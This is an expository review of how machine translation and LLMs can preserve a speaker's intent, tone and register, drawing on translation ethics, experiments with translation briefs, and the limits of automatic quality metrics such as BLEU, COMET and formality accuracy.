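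The speaker's own usage is the most faithful norm to follow, but also the hardest to translate. German has no equivalent of African American English, and a translator who used Bavarian dialect would make the speaker sound Bavarian. Imitation can also go too far within a single language. When Kou and colleagues added enough training examples that rewarded dialect, replies to Singlish speakers contained between 1.07 and 9.47 times as many of the trained features as the users' own requests, and people who wrote Standard English began to receive dialect as well. They got better results in a small model by penalising too much dialect as well as too little. They leave it to the people who speak a dialect to decide whether a model should answer in it at all.

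A translator can follow different people's norms for different choices. The pronoun should normally follow the readers' local usage, because they will decide whether it is rude. The text should sound as relaxed or careful as the speaker. If the buyer writes "gonna" to her friend in Berlin, the German should be casual, with *du* and short everyday words. It doesn't need a Berlin accent, which would give her friend a false impression of her.

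## Whose intent counts and how to state it

When the buyer translates her own email to her friend in Berlin, the model only has to work out what she wants. Often, though, one person writes a text, another asks for the translation and a third relies on it, and one translation may not satisfy all three. Suppose a manager dictates a furious complaint to a supplier, and his assistant asks a chatbot to put it into German. The manager wants the supplier to feel his anger, the assistant wants to avoid a row, and the supplier needs to know whether the threat to cancel the contract is serious.

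### Author, client and reader

*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues, 2025) repeats an established division of machine translation into three uses. In *assimilation*, someone wants to know what a foreign text says. In *dissemination*, someone publishes a translation or sends it to others. In *communication*, people write or talk to each other through the translation.

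The division helps show whose intent matters. In assimilation, the reader requests the translation and rarely wants the original improved. For example, a supplier who pastes a buyer's email into a translator wants to know how annoyed the buyer is. In dissemination, the author or her employer usually requests the translation and hopes it will affect readers in some way. In a conversation, both sides depend on the same translator, and each would object to changes that favoured the other.

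It is often unclear from a request whether the translation is for the sender or the recipient. "Translate this into German", followed by the invoice email, could come from the buyer before she sends it or from the supplier after he receives it. The language of the request is one clue, since someone who writes it in German probably wants to read the email rather than send it. Professional translators avoid the problem by asking for a brief, which covers details such as the translation's purpose, where it will appear, and the readers' background. But Carpuat and colleagues cite an estimate that 99.97 per cent of people who use machine translation are not professional translators, and many of them don't know they could provide a brief.

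### Fidelity to the source or to the purpose

Codes of conduct for interpreters put the speaker's message first. The standard one in Australia is the *Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct* (2012) from AUSIT, the national professional association. Interpreters and translators must show that they know it to gain national certification, according to AUSIT's *For Students, Educators & Researchers*. The code makes them responsible for conveying the message completely and accurately, but not for what people choose to communicate, so they "do not soften, strengthen or alter the messages being conveyed". NAATI's *AUSIT Code of Ethics and Code of Conduct Review* reports that a working group has been reviewing the code since August 2025, so the wording may change.

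The code defines accuracy as preserving both content and intent, so an interpreter doesn't have to translate literally. She can replace an idiom or drop a *señor* that would sound servile in English, but she can't make the speaker nicer than they meant to be. The rule makes sense for her job because people on both sides rely on her and usually neither can check her work.

Carpuat and colleagues begin by asking whether a translation suits the goals of the people who use it. Merx and colleagues summarise this as a call for translations to be faithful to their purpose and not merely to the source. When discussing ethics, however, Carpuat and colleagues describe several rival positions without choosing one. Some theorists expect the translator to preserve the precise meaning and form of the original. Others, following Justa Holz-Mänttäri, judge her by whether she carries out the client's instructions,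 even if that means changing the text or using it only as inspiration. A third group sees translation as a way to challenge inequality, which may require her to refuse the job. Carpuat and colleagues add that, under any of these approaches, the right decision depends on the text and the situation.

Translating to suit the client's purpose is easy to defend when the client is also the author. A company that wants its safety leaflet to prevent accidents doesn't benefit from a close translation that nobody understands. The approach is much harder to defend when the client and the author have opposing interests. If a landlord orders a translation of a tenant's complaint about damp for a tribunal, his purpose is to win, and a translator who served it would make the damp sound minor. Nord's duty of loyalty to the author was meant to prevent this. The tribunal also has a claim to an accurate translation,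 because it needs to know what the tenant wrote. The client's purpose can therefore determine much of the wording, but it doesn't entitle him to a false account of what someone else said.

### Making a rude message polite

Suppose a buyer types, "This is the third bloody invoice you've got wrong. Sort it out or I'm finding another supplier," and asks for a polite German version. An interpreter who softened this unasked would break AUSIT's rule, but here the buyer has chosen to change her own message. If she had first rewritten the email politely in English, even a strict interpreter would have translated the polite version. The two principles lead to the same answer, and the model should do as she asks.

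It can still do so badly. *Leider ist nun bereits die dritte Rechnung fehlerhaft. Wenn sich das nicht ändert, muss ich mir einen anderen Lieferanten suchen* ("Unfortunately this is now the third incorrect invoice. If this doesn't change, I will have to look for another supplier") removes the swearing but keeps the complaint and the threat. *Wir würden uns über eine korrigierte Rechnung freuen* ("We would be glad to receive a corrected invoice") is even more polite, but it changes her position when she asked only for a different tone. The supplier would have no idea that he was about to lose a customer.

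The principles diverge when the manager wrote the message and his assistant wants it polite. If he expects her to tidy up his letters, as many managers do, she is carrying out his wishes. If he doesn't, she is doing what the daughter in Hale's anecdote did when she turned her father's insult into a refusal of an offer. A model can't check which case applies. Refusing would be excessive for an ordinary business letter. The model could instead write the polite version, keep the threat, and tell the assistant what it toned down so she can decide whether to ask her manager.

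A supplier might also ask for a polite version of the buyer's email because he is tired of being sworn at. He is free to read whatever version he likes, and he knows this one is milder than the original. But if he forwards it to his lawyer as a translation, the lawyer could misjudge the buyer's tone. A short label, such as "softened at your request", would prevent this.

In a live conversation through one phone, the buyer could reasonably set the translator to make her German more polite. If the same setting also softened the supplier's replies, she might not notice that he was losing patience, and he would never have agreed to the change. A politeness setting should therefore apply only to the speech of the person who chose it.

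A request for a certain tone is also not permission to add facts. In the experiment by Tenzer and colleagues, a prompt for "phrases that convey humility and respect" led GPT-4.5 to invent an admission of fault. Anyone who writes such a prompt needs to say what the model must not concede.

### Formality tags

Before LLMs, researchers let users control tone by adding a label to the text. *Machine Translation to Control Formality Features in the Target Language* (Tyagi, Jung and Lee, 2023) describes one such method, which Rico Sennrich and colleagues introduced in 2016. The developer attaches a tag meaning "formal" or "informal" to each source sentence, and during training the system learns which German forms go with each tag. The user then adds the tag for the form she wants.

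Tags have practical drawbacks. Rippeth, Agrawal and Carpuat (2022), in *Controlling Translation Formality Using Pre-trained Multilingual Language Models*, point out that a tag has to be in the system's vocabulary when training begins, which makes it awkward to add to an existing model. They used a learned list of numbers instead:

*Z = E(x)*, *V = Emb(f)*, *y = D(Z + V)*

The encoder turns the English sentence into numbers. Each level of formality (formal, informal or neutral) has its own numbers, and those for the chosen level are added to the sentence's numbers. The decoder writes the translation from the sum, so the same sentence is translated differently when the level changes.

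The method worked well on a small scale. Without a label, an ordinary English–German system wrote formal German in 33.8 per cent of the development sentences that the measure could classify. After training on a few hundred examples with both formal and informal translations, one of the adapted models produced the requested form every time. Rippeth and colleagues warn that the development set was too small for firm conclusions. Because paired examples are expensive, they also tried labelling ordinary translations automatically, using grammatical rules for some languages and classifiers for others.

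A more basic limitation of formality tags is that the user has to know which one is right. A buyer who speaks no German can say that she has never met the supplier, but she may not know that this calls for *Sie*. A formality tag also can't indicate whether "excuse me" is an apology or an attempt to get past someone.

### "Your majesty"

Garcia and Firat (2022), in *Using natural language prompts for machine translation*, found a way to influence a system that had no formality setting. They took 100 English news sentences containing "you", put "Your majesty:" in front of each, ran them through Google Translate, and deleted the translated greeting. Native speakers counted the pronouns, and the score was the number of formal translations minus the number of informal ones.

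| Target language | Without the greeting | With "Your majesty:" |
|---|---|---|
| French | −6 | 11 |
| Spanish | −34 | 89 |
| German | 40 | 74 |
| Telugu | 93 | 99 |
| Turkish | 23 | 59 |

Spanish changed most, from mainly informal to almost entirely formal. Telugu was already formal and had little room to change. The French score rose by only 17 points. This doesn't show how many sentences changed from *tu* to *vous*, because translations without a "you" count as zero.

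This greeting made formal words more probable, just as "sir" does, because sentences addressed to royalty are formal. Nobody had trained Google Translate to treat it as an instruction. The greeting could also affect words other than the pronoun. In Garcia and Firat's example, the Spanish verb for "got" changed from the everyday *sacaste* to *obtuvo*, which they consider more formal. That suits a letter to a monarch, but a user who wanted only the respectful pronoun might not want the rest of the sentence made more formal.

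### What a brief adds

With an LLM, the user can describe the situation in ordinary language. In the largest test of whether this helps, Merx and colleagues took 504 English texts, most of them single sentences, from a benchmark that records each text's source and tone. An LLM turned each record into a brief of one to three sentences, and a person revised it. Models then translated the texts into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese, with and without the brief. In a third version, the models received five translations of similar sentences as examples instead of the brief.

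The briefs could change more than a pronoun. Without a brief, Gemma-3-27B translated "Once upon a time, there lived a husband and wife in a village" into matter-of-fact Javanese. When the brief specified a traditional fairy tale suitable for children, the model began its translation with *Ing jaman biyen*, a storyteller's opening.

The table gives averages across the five languages. An LLM judge scored both adaptedness and accuracy of meaning out of 100.

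| Model | Adaptedness without a brief | Change with a brief | Change with five examples | Change in meaning score with a brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9 | +1.9 | +2.2 | −4.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.2 | +11.1 | +2.9 | +2.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 82.6 | +9.1 | +1.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.2 | +10.2 | +1.4 | +3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.7 | +9.7 | +0.7 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3 | +10.4 | not given | +3.7 |

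For models with at least 12 billion parameters, a brief raised adaptedness by about 10 points, several times as much as the examples did. GPT-5.4 gained about as much as the smaller models, so the benefit doesn't seem to disappear as models improve. Briefs also raised the meaning score slightly, but this result is less certain, because the score fell for Gemma-3-27B's translations into French and Khmer when the judge couldn't see the briefs.

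The gains were largest in informal text. Gemma-3-27B improved by 16.5 points on conversation and 14.8 on social-media comments, but only 2.5 on how-to instructions. On a second benchmark, covering more than 50 languages, its average gain was 16.9 points. Gains were 20 to 28 points for Arabic and Japanese, which have elaborate ways of marking respect, and 13 to 16 for French, Italian and Dutch. The paper's text says that very-low-resource languages such as Gujarati and Zulu benefited little, but one of its tables lists gains of 17.8 and 14.2 for those two.

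These numbers partly measure the value of information. The briefs contained facts that the sentence alone didn't, such as that the speakers were friends or that a remark was sarcastic. The judge scored every translation against those facts, even when the model hadn't been given the brief. This fairly represents what happens when a buyer doesn't mention that the supplier is an old friend, but it doesn't mean that the uninstructed translations were bad for every purpose.

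### Describing the situation or naming the register

In the formality test, describing the situation produced the intended register nearly as often as naming the register did (93.1 against 95.0 per cent). Guessing would score 50 per cent, so the description improved on chance by 43.1 percentage points and the explicit instruction by 45.0, which makes the description's gain about 96 per cent of the instruction's.

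A third prompt both named the register and described the audience and the kind of text, but its results averaged only 88.4 per cent. It scored 97 or more in Spanish, Italian and Dutch, but 78.9 in French, 79.4 in Japanese and 71.1 in Hindi. Merx and colleagues don't explain this. Some of the descriptions may have conflicted with the named register, for instance by asking for informal language in a setting where Hindi speakers would normally be respectful.

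Whether context or an explicit instruction helps more depends on how well the model handles the language. Merx and colleagues split their briefs into a *context* part ("a conversation between two female friends") and a *purpose* part ("use casual, colloquial language"), and gave Gemma-3-27B one at a time. In Ukrainian, the context alone provided 76 per cent of the full brief's benefit and the purpose alone 61 per cent. In Javanese, the context provided 42 per cent and the purpose 79 per cent. The model could apparently produce casual Ukrainian from a description of the speakers, but needed an explicit instruction to do the same in Javanese.

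### Briefs that models write for themselves

Most people won't write a brief for every message, so Merx and colleagues had models write their own. The model read the whole English paragraph with one sentence marked, described the likely setting, audience and tone, and then translated the sentence using that description. This raised adaptedness by 6.5 points for Gemma-3-27B and 8.2 for Gemma-4-31B, or 71 and 80 per cent of the gain from the human-revised briefs. Giving Gemma-3-27B the same paragraph without having it write a description first had made almost no difference.

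This is probably because writing the brief makes the model decide who is talking to whom before it chooses any words, which it otherwise tends not to do.

Writing a brief can also lose information. In the gender test, Gemma-3-27B was right 67.5 per cent of the time when given the previous sentence, but 60.7 per cent when given its own brief. A summary of setting and tone can leave out that the doctor is a woman. Using both the brief and the original paragraph might avoid this, though the experiment didn't test that combination.

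A brief that the model writes for itself is still a guess. If nothing in the buyer's email shows that she and the supplier are friends, the model may assume they are strangers and translate the whole email accordingly. The buyer would normally never see the brief, but if the software displayed it ("I have assumed that you don't know this person"), she could correct one English sentence instead of trying to judge the German.

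### When instructions make translation worse

Small models sometimes failed completely when given a brief. Gemma-3-4B wrote in the wrong language or didn't translate at all in 7.0 per cent of its Javanese attempts without a brief, and in 45.5 per cent with one. In Ukrainian the rate rose from 2.6 to 16.5 per cent. It often wrote Indonesian instead of Javanese, or answered a question it should have translated. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions failed less than 0.6 per cent of the time with or without a brief.

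Size isn't the only cause. Qwen3.5-4B, a similarly small model, had almost no such failures in Indonesian, the only language in which the researchers tested it. Training Gemma-3-4B on translations that the 27-billion-parameter model had written with briefs also largely fixed the problem. Its failure rate fell to zero in Ukrainian and to 4.0 per cent in Javanese. Training on Ukrainian alone cut the Javanese rate to 7.6 per cent, so the model had mainly needed to learn how to use a brief, rather than more Javanese. Until developers train very small models this way, someone using one for a less common language may get better results from a request without a brief.

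### Do longer briefs help?

Haznitrama and Oh's comparison of translations with and without context also included two longer briefs. The table shows the percentage of criteria the seven LLMs met on the difficult scenes.

| Brief | All seven models | Into Korean | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Tiny Aya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal translation, no context | 36.4 | 32.1 | 40.3 | 25.9 |
| Literal translation, with context | 40.3 | 35.8 | 44.9 | 28.7 |
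| Full specification | 49.0 | 49.1 | 64.1 | 28.1 |
| Cultural guidance | 51.3 | 52.4 | 75.2 | 30.2 |

The largest increase in the average, from 40.3 to 49.0, is hard to interpret. Both shorter briefs told the model to translate literally and not to adapt the tone, while the full specification asked for a suitable tone and cultural adjustments. Some of the improvement must come from removing those instructions, so 36.4 per cent isn't what a user would get from a simple "translate this". Haznitrama and Oh also didn't test whether the length of the brief alone made a difference.

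The last brief told the model to translate freely and explain important cultural information in brackets, and it included notes on the two languages and cultures. The LLM that wrote the criteria had used the same kind of notes, which probably gave this brief an advantage. Even so, the brief's effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro met almost twice as many criteria with the richest brief as with the barest, while Tiny Aya, the smallest LLM in the study, barely improved. Two models did worse with the cultural brief than with the plain specification, although the difficult scenes were chosen partly from one of these models' failures.

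The specification came from Kayano and Sugawara (2025), in *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*. They drew on professional standards to list eight things a client might specify. Purpose, audience, and style and tone are essential for every job. The other five are terminology, legal and industry requirements, cultural adaptation, length and layout, and regional variety.

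They tested the approach on corporate philosophy statements from 33 Japanese companies' investor reports. Each statement had five English versions: the company's own, one from Google Translate, one from ChatGPT with a basic prompt, one from ChatGPT with a specification, and a Google translation that ChatGPT had revised using the specification. Eighteen native English speakers, most with degrees in fields such as finance, ranked the versions by appeal without seeing the Japanese. They preferred the ChatGPT version made with the specification to the basic one, though the effect was small. The revised Google translation did best on average, and the companies' own versions came last most often.

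Two professionals also marked errors. One scored the translation made with a specification better than the one made with a basic prompt (0.70 against 1.04, where lower is better), but the other scored them almost the same (1.29 against 1.28). A style error counted more than twice as much as an accuracy error, so the scoring favoured polish. The evidence that a specification beat a basic prompt is therefore weaker than the evidence that ChatGPT beat the companies' translators.

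The experiment's specification served the companies' purpose of appealing to investors, so appeal was a reasonable test of whether the translation worked for them. But investors want to know what the company said, and the readers who ranked the translations couldn't check that. Kayano and Sugawara found no serious accuracy errors, but they note that ChatGPT occasionally added information that wasn't in the source. Such additions may be harmless in a statement of values but would be harmful in a profit forecast.

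### A brief for the invoice email

The buyer's email is only two sentences long, so a full brief is longer than the text. Here is one for the Japanese supplier whom she has never met:

> Translate the email below into Japanese. I am a buyer at a small British furniture company, writing to Mr Tanaka in the accounts department of our supplier in Osaka. We have never met and have only exchanged a few emails. His invoice charges us for 120 chairs, but we received 100. I won't pay this invoice, and I need a corrected one by Friday. I also want to keep a good relationship with him. Be courteous and businesslike but not especially humble, as a Japanese customer normally would be when writing to a supplier. You can add the usual greeting and closing, and a conventional apology for refusing. Don't suggest that the mistake was ours, add reasons or promises, or make the refusal or the deadline sound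 negotiable. If something I haven't told you would change the wording, ask me first. After the translation, tell me in English about anything you added, left out or softened.

The first paragraph gives the relationship, which a model that is good at Japanese can use to choose the verb forms. The second gives the purpose. It includes the reason for the refusal as context, but the email doesn't state that reason, so the brief later forbids adding reasons. The third names a tone in case the description isn't enough, and it limits cultural adaptation so that the model doesn't treat an admission of fault as good manners. "As a Japanese customer normally would" lets the model draw on actual business emails and avoids generalisations about Japanese culture.

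For the friend who freelances for her, she would replace the first paragraph with "Kenji is an old friend who does freelance work for me, and we always write to each other casually", and cut the request for businesslike language. She wouldn't need to mention verb endings in either version.

Few people will write this much to get an invoice corrected, and they may not need to. In the experiment by Tenzer and colleagues, a short description of the writer, the reader and the tone produced most of the improvement. A prompt such as "This is to a supplier I've never met; be polite, but make it clear that I'm refusing the invoice" would cover the main risks. Tenzer and colleagues expect such short prompts to work mainly for languages and cultures that are well represented in the training data. For others, a user would do better to describe the conventions or ask a speaker of the language.

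### What translation software lets users say

A brief is useful only if the software accepts one. When Garcia and Firat tried their greeting in Google Translate in 2022, users could only choose the two languages and enter the text. A year later, Tyagi and colleagues complained that Google Translate couldn't follow a particular register, which fits Garcia and Firat's experience. They also complained that it mainly produced formal translations, but Garcia and Firat's Spanish results were mostly informal until they addressed the reader as royalty. In Haznitrama and Oh's 2026 comparison, Google Translate and the other two dedicated translation systems still received only the text and the language pair, while the LLMs received a full brief.

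A chatbot accepts any brief that the user can put into words. Kayano and Sugawara used ChatGPT's public interface because an office worker could do the same without programming. But nothing in an empty text box indicates that the supplier's age or the length of the friendship might matter. Tenzer and colleagues recommend building options for cultural sensitivity into the interface. For example, the user could fill in a short form saying who is writing, who will read the text, and what should happen afterwards. That would be more useful than a formal/informal switch, because the buyer knows these things even if she knows nothing about German pronouns. Since models can write their own briefs, the software could also fill in the form from the email and let her correct it.

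### When to infer, ask, offer alternatives or add a note

A model that asked about every missing detail would be exhausting to use. Whether a question is worthwhile depends on how likely the model is to guess wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do. As a rough rule, it should ask when

*p × L > q*

where *p* is the chance of a wrong guess, *L* is the cost of the mistake, and *q* is the cost of interrupting the user. If there is a 40 per cent chance that *Sie* is wrong, and a wrong pronoun would cost the buyer ten minutes of awkward explanation, guessing costs her four minutes on average. Answering "Do you know him personally?" takes a few seconds. For a tourist asking the way to the station, *L* is close to zero and the model should just translate.

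Estimating *p* is the hard part. If a model gives *Könnten* a probability of 60 per cent, that figure reflects how often the word follows similar text, not the chance that the supplier is a stranger. The model may also be confident for a bad reason, such as an American's habit of using first names. It would do better to look for evidence of the relationship in the text or the request, and to treat the relationship as unknown if there is none.

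| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infer | The text settles the matter, or a mistake would do little harm | "Could you send it, sir?" becomes *Sie* |
| Ask | A mistake would be costly and the user can answer | Did the Japanese company mean "we will consider it" as a refusal? |
| Offer alternatives | There are two or three likely situations, each easy to describe | One German email for a stranger and one for a friend |
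| Add a note | The translation hides or changes something the reader may need | The apology in the Japanese email is a formula and doesn't admit fault |

Offering alternatives works well for short messages, where reading two versions takes little time. Carpuat and colleagues report that seeing output from more than one translation system can help people understand a foreign text. But if the buyer can't read German, she can't choose between two German emails without an explanation. The model has to label each one in English with the situation it suits, such as "if you have never met" or "if you are friends", rather than "formal" or "informal".

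Translating the German back into English wouldn't solve this, because *Sie* and *du* both come back as "you". Carpuat and colleagues also describe an experiment in which back-translation made people more confident in the text they were sending but didn't improve it. A sentence explaining the choice, such as "This version addresses him as someone you don't know", would let her see which form of address was used.

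Notes are most useful to someone reading a translation to find out what another person said. They should be separate from the translation so nobody mistakes them for the author's words. In their cultural brief, Haznitrama and Oh told models to put explanations in brackets inside the message. This is convenient in a chat, but the recipient could easily think the speaker had added them.

Sometimes a model can't ask anyone. An online shop may translate thousands of customer messages overnight, using software that rejects anything except the translation. The shop then has to write one brief for all the messages, and should say what the model should do when a message doesn't fit. For example, a complaint that might contain a threat could go to an employee along with the original. Merx and colleagues and Haznitrama and Oh imposed the same restriction in their tests by telling models to give only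 the translation. That makes outputs easier to compare, but it forces a model to guess like all the others even if it would sensibly have asked the buyer whether she knew the supplier.

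## Measuring faithfulness to intent

A buyer who can't read Japanese can't check whether a model followed her instructions, so someone else has to test the model before she relies on it. Because reading thousands of translations is slow and expensive, developers mostly use automatic scores. The common ones compare a translation with its source or with another translation, and neither comparison shows whether the recipient will find her email rude.

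### What the standard scores measure

BLEU, a score from 2002, compares a translation with a *reference* translation, usually written by a person. It counts how many of the translation's words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the reference, and it penalises translations that are too short. Another score, chrF, counts short sequences of letters instead, so a different form of the right word gets partial credit.

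Suppose the reference for the second sentence of the invoice email is the German from the opening section, *Könnten Sie mir bis Freitag die korrigierte Rechnung schicken?* The table compares two other translations with it.

| Translation | Words that match | Pairs of words that match |
|---|---|---|
| Könntest du mir bis Freitag die korrigierte Rechnung schicken? | 7 of 9 | 6 of 8 |
| Würden Sie mir die berichtigte Rechnung bitte bis Freitag zusenden? | 6 of 10 | 2 of 9 |

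The first translation calls a stranger *du*, yet it scores much better than the second, which is a courteous request in different words. Comparing letters instead of words wouldn't solve this, since *Könntest* shares most of its letters with *Könnten*.

COMET, which was trained on human ratings, can match *berichtigte* with *korrigierte*, since both mean "corrected". Versions such as CometKiwi work without a reference translation, which is called *quality estimation*. But none of these metrics takes the audience as an input. If the buyer sends the same English sentence to a stranger and to a friend, the *du* translation gets the same score both times, although it is wrong for the stranger.

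Human evaluators can do better if they know the situation. With Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they mark each error, give it a category and a severity, and add up the penalties. In error-span annotation, which is simpler, they mark minor and major errors and then rate the translation from 0 to 100 for how much of the meaning it preserves. Evaluators can record a wrong *du* with either method, but only if they know who is writing to whom.

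The categories can also hide what went wrong. Fong and Hayashi used a version of MQM designed for chat, in which a clumsy literal question and a string of monotonous "yeah"s both counted as "unnatural style". The first would fall under local conventions in ordinary MQM, while the second is a failure to sound like an attentive listener. A developer would need to fix them in different ways.

*Omnilingual MT* compared automatic scores with human judgements. The two usually agreed, but the automatic scores did not capture mismatches of register, which were more obvious in translations out of English. The automatic scores also tended to favour literal translations.

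### Scores that fall when a brief helps

Merx and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that these scores can mislead. Their briefs made translations fit the intended audience better, according to an LLM judge. But for Gemma-3-27B, the same briefs lowered COMET in all five languages by 0.014 to 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words, by 3.7 to 11.1 points out of 100.

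The disagreement occurred mostly on informal text. In 21 to 50 per cent of cases from conversation and social media, depending on the language and type of text, the judge preferred the translation made with a brief while COMET gave a higher score to the one made without it. For instructions and general web pages, the figure was closer to 10 per cent. The human reference translations were rather formal, which probably lowered COMET's scores for casual translations.

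COMET may be right in some of these cases. When the brief called for sarcasm between friends, the model translated "I am glad that you agree" as *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*. *Finalement* ("in the end") makes the sarcasm work, but it isn't in the English, so there is some reason to count it as an addition when scoring without the brief.

Briefs often led Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, to write Indonesian instead of Javanese, yet its COMET score for Javanese rose from 0.625 to 0.707, presumably because COMET didn't detect the wrong language. A developer who relied on COMET alone would have concluded that briefs helped Gemma-3-4B and made a better model's translations worse.

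Fong and Hayashi's examples suggest that COMET gives an adaptation a higher score when the reference translator happened to make the same one. "Yes, I believe I do" scored 0.921 and "Yes, I do" scored 0.830 against the reference "Yes I believe so". For another line, they thought the model's version was better than the rather literal reference, but it scored lower than a plainer attempt. COMET also requires one translated line for each original line, so translations that split a long speech into several shorter lines scored lower, even when this sounded more like conversation.

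### Idioms

Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, tested whether automatic scores can tell a good translation of an idiom from a bad one. They collected 163 examples across nine languages, each pairing an English sentence with an idiomatic translation and an absurdly literal one. For "That name doesn't ring a bell", the idiomatic Spanish version was *Ese nombre no me suena*, which is what a Spaniard would say, and the literal one was *Ese nombre no toca una campana*, which refers to a physical bell. They also joined the sentences into longer passages.

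Eleven quality-estimation systems and ten open-weight LLMs scored both versions. Marmonier and colleagues then calculated

*preference ratio = average score of literal versions / average score of idiomatic versions*

and inverted it for metrics on which a low score is good. A ratio above 1 means that the system preferred the bad translations. The table gives results for some of the systems.

| System | French | Greek | Chinese |
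|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (2022) | 1.22 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| XCOMET-XL | 1.50 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| MetricX-24 XXL | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 1.18 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

With reasoning switched on for the LLMs that allow it, 11 of the 21 systems preferred literal versions in most languages, and 18 did so in at least one. Only Gemma-4-31B and the two larger versions of MetricX-24, a Google metric, preferred idiomatic versions in all nine languages. Larger and newer systems generally did better, probably because recognising an idiom depends on its having appeared in the training data. OLMo-3-32B, which had much less multilingual training, did worse than other LLMs of its size.

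A harder test used three-sentence passages with none, one, two or all of the idioms translated literally. A system that always ranked the four versions correctly would score 1, and random ranking would average 0. Gemma-4-31B scored between 0.72 and 1.00 depending on the language, while the largest MetricX-24 model scored only 0.36 in Arabic and 0.39 in French.

In Marmonier and colleagues' tests, XCOMET-XL, the version of COMET that Merx and colleagues used, had one of the stronger biases towards literal French, so its lower scores for freer translations are weak evidence that those translations were worse. Khan and Akter's scores for Urdu idioms also came from XCOMET and may undervalue natural English, although the tests covered neither Urdu nor translation into English.

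The test is also limited because it left out the leading commercial models and used only idioms with a ready equivalent in the other language. The proverb about porridge without rice works well when translated literally into English, so a metric that penalised every literal translation would score that one incorrectly.

### Counting formal and informal words

A more direct way to measure register is to look for words that show it. *Formality accuracy*, the official score for CoCoA-MT, does this with the dataset's marked words:

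*formality accuracy = outputs with the requested markers / outputs with any marker*

As Rippeth and colleagues point out, the score depends on the markers found in the output, not on how many there should have been. Suppose someone asks for 100 formal German translations. Only 40 contain a marked word, and 38 of those are formal. The accuracy is 38/40, or 95 per cent, but only 38 of the 100 translations are known to be formal. Some of the other 60 may be good sentences that avoid "you" or use a polite phrase missing from the list, and others may not be translations at all.

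The score therefore needs to be published with its *coverage*, the share of outputs that contain a marker. Here coverage is 40 per cent, and multiplying it by the accuracy shows that 38 per cent of all outputs are known to be right. If coverage isn't reported, a model could appear more accurate by omitting markers from difficult sentences.

Merx and colleagues found a worse version of this problem in a test of gender. The test's official score counts a translation as correct if it contains no word of the wrong gender, so an empty translation scores 100 per cent and a copy of the English scores at least 90.7. When they also required a word of the right gender, Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell from 72.8 to 59.2 per cent. Word lists can also mark a correct translation as wrong. In one case, the French *le 17 mars* ("17 March") counted as masculine only because the reference had used *du* instead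 of *le*.

Even with full coverage, formality accuracy can't detect a blunt request with a polite ending, such as *okutte kudasai*.

### Scoring adaptedness

Merx and colleagues' adaptedness score covers more than pronouns. A person or model reads the brief and rates how well the whole translation fits it, from 0 (not adapted at all) through 33 (minimally adapted) and 66 (mostly adapted) to 100 (perfectly adapted). A separate score covers meaning.

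The two scores were closely correlated (0.86) across 800 translations rated by native speakers, 160 in each of five languages. But they differed by more than 20 points for 12 per cent of translations, and for 21.4 per cent of those from conversations, and a single score would not show these differences.

Most of the study's results come from an LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash. It was given the source, the brief and the translation, but no information about whether the translator had seen the brief. The table shows how closely its scores, and those of two automatic metrics, correlated with the human scores, where 1 is perfect agreement.

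| Language | Judge, adaptedness | Judge, meaning | COMET, meaning | chrF++, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Indonesian | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Javanese | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Ukrainian | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Khmer | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The judge was better at scoring meaning than adaptedness in every language. Based on the squared correlations, its scores account for roughly 67 per cent of the variation in adaptedness ratings in French but only 29 per cent in Khmer. Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning, a more powerful judge, matched Flash on meaning and was slightly worse on adaptedness.

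The researchers recruited only one rater per language, through personal contacts. The low Ukrainian figure could mean that the judge is poor at assessing Ukrainian tone, or that the Ukrainian rater has unusual tastes. A second Ukrainian rater would have helped to show which.

Merx and colleagues also tested how the judge's scores depend on what it sees and what it is asked to score. In the main experiment, briefs raised the meaning scores of Gemma-3-27B's French translations by 2.4 points and its Khmer ones by 1.2. When they hid the brief from the judge and asked only about meaning, briefs instead lowered the scores by 2.3 points in French and 3.4 in Khmer. When they hid the source and asked only about adaptedness, briefs still raised the scores, by 12.7 points in French and 7.2 in Khmer.

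The improvement in adaptedness is therefore fairly secure, but the improvement in meaning isn't. A judge that hasn't been told about the sarcasm may wrongly mark *finalement* as an error. A judge given the brief may also let a good tone raise its score for meaning. The human ratings can't settle this, because the raters had read the brief too. A cleaner method would have one group of bilingual readers check the facts without the brief and another group judge the tone with it.

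### A checklist in three layers

A single score for tone doesn't show what to fix. The yes/no questions that Haznitrama and Oh used are more helpful because they are divided into three layers. The first layer, on meaning, covers the accuracy of facts, names and quantities. The second, on conversational purpose, covers whether a request still works as a request and has the right tone. The third, on social fit, covers matters such as honorifics, closeness and saving face.

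Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions for each scene, using the dialogue, the relationship between the speakers and notes on both cultures. It then answered them for each translation. The result for a scene is its *pass rate*:

*p = questions answered yes / all questions for that scene*

The overall score is the average over 5,624 scenes. Scenes average about 16 questions, of which only 3 are about meaning, so more than 80 per cent of the score concerns purpose and social fit.

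The decline from layer to layer, which all ten systems shared, is clear from their average pass rates for groups of similar questions.

| Translation into | Meaning | Purpose and tone | Social fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 83.2 | 66.8 | 55.6 |
| Arabic | 69.9 | 56.8 | 51.4 |
| Indonesian | 84.4 | 75.1 | 66.0 |
| Bengali | 85.3 | 71.7 | 67.9 |

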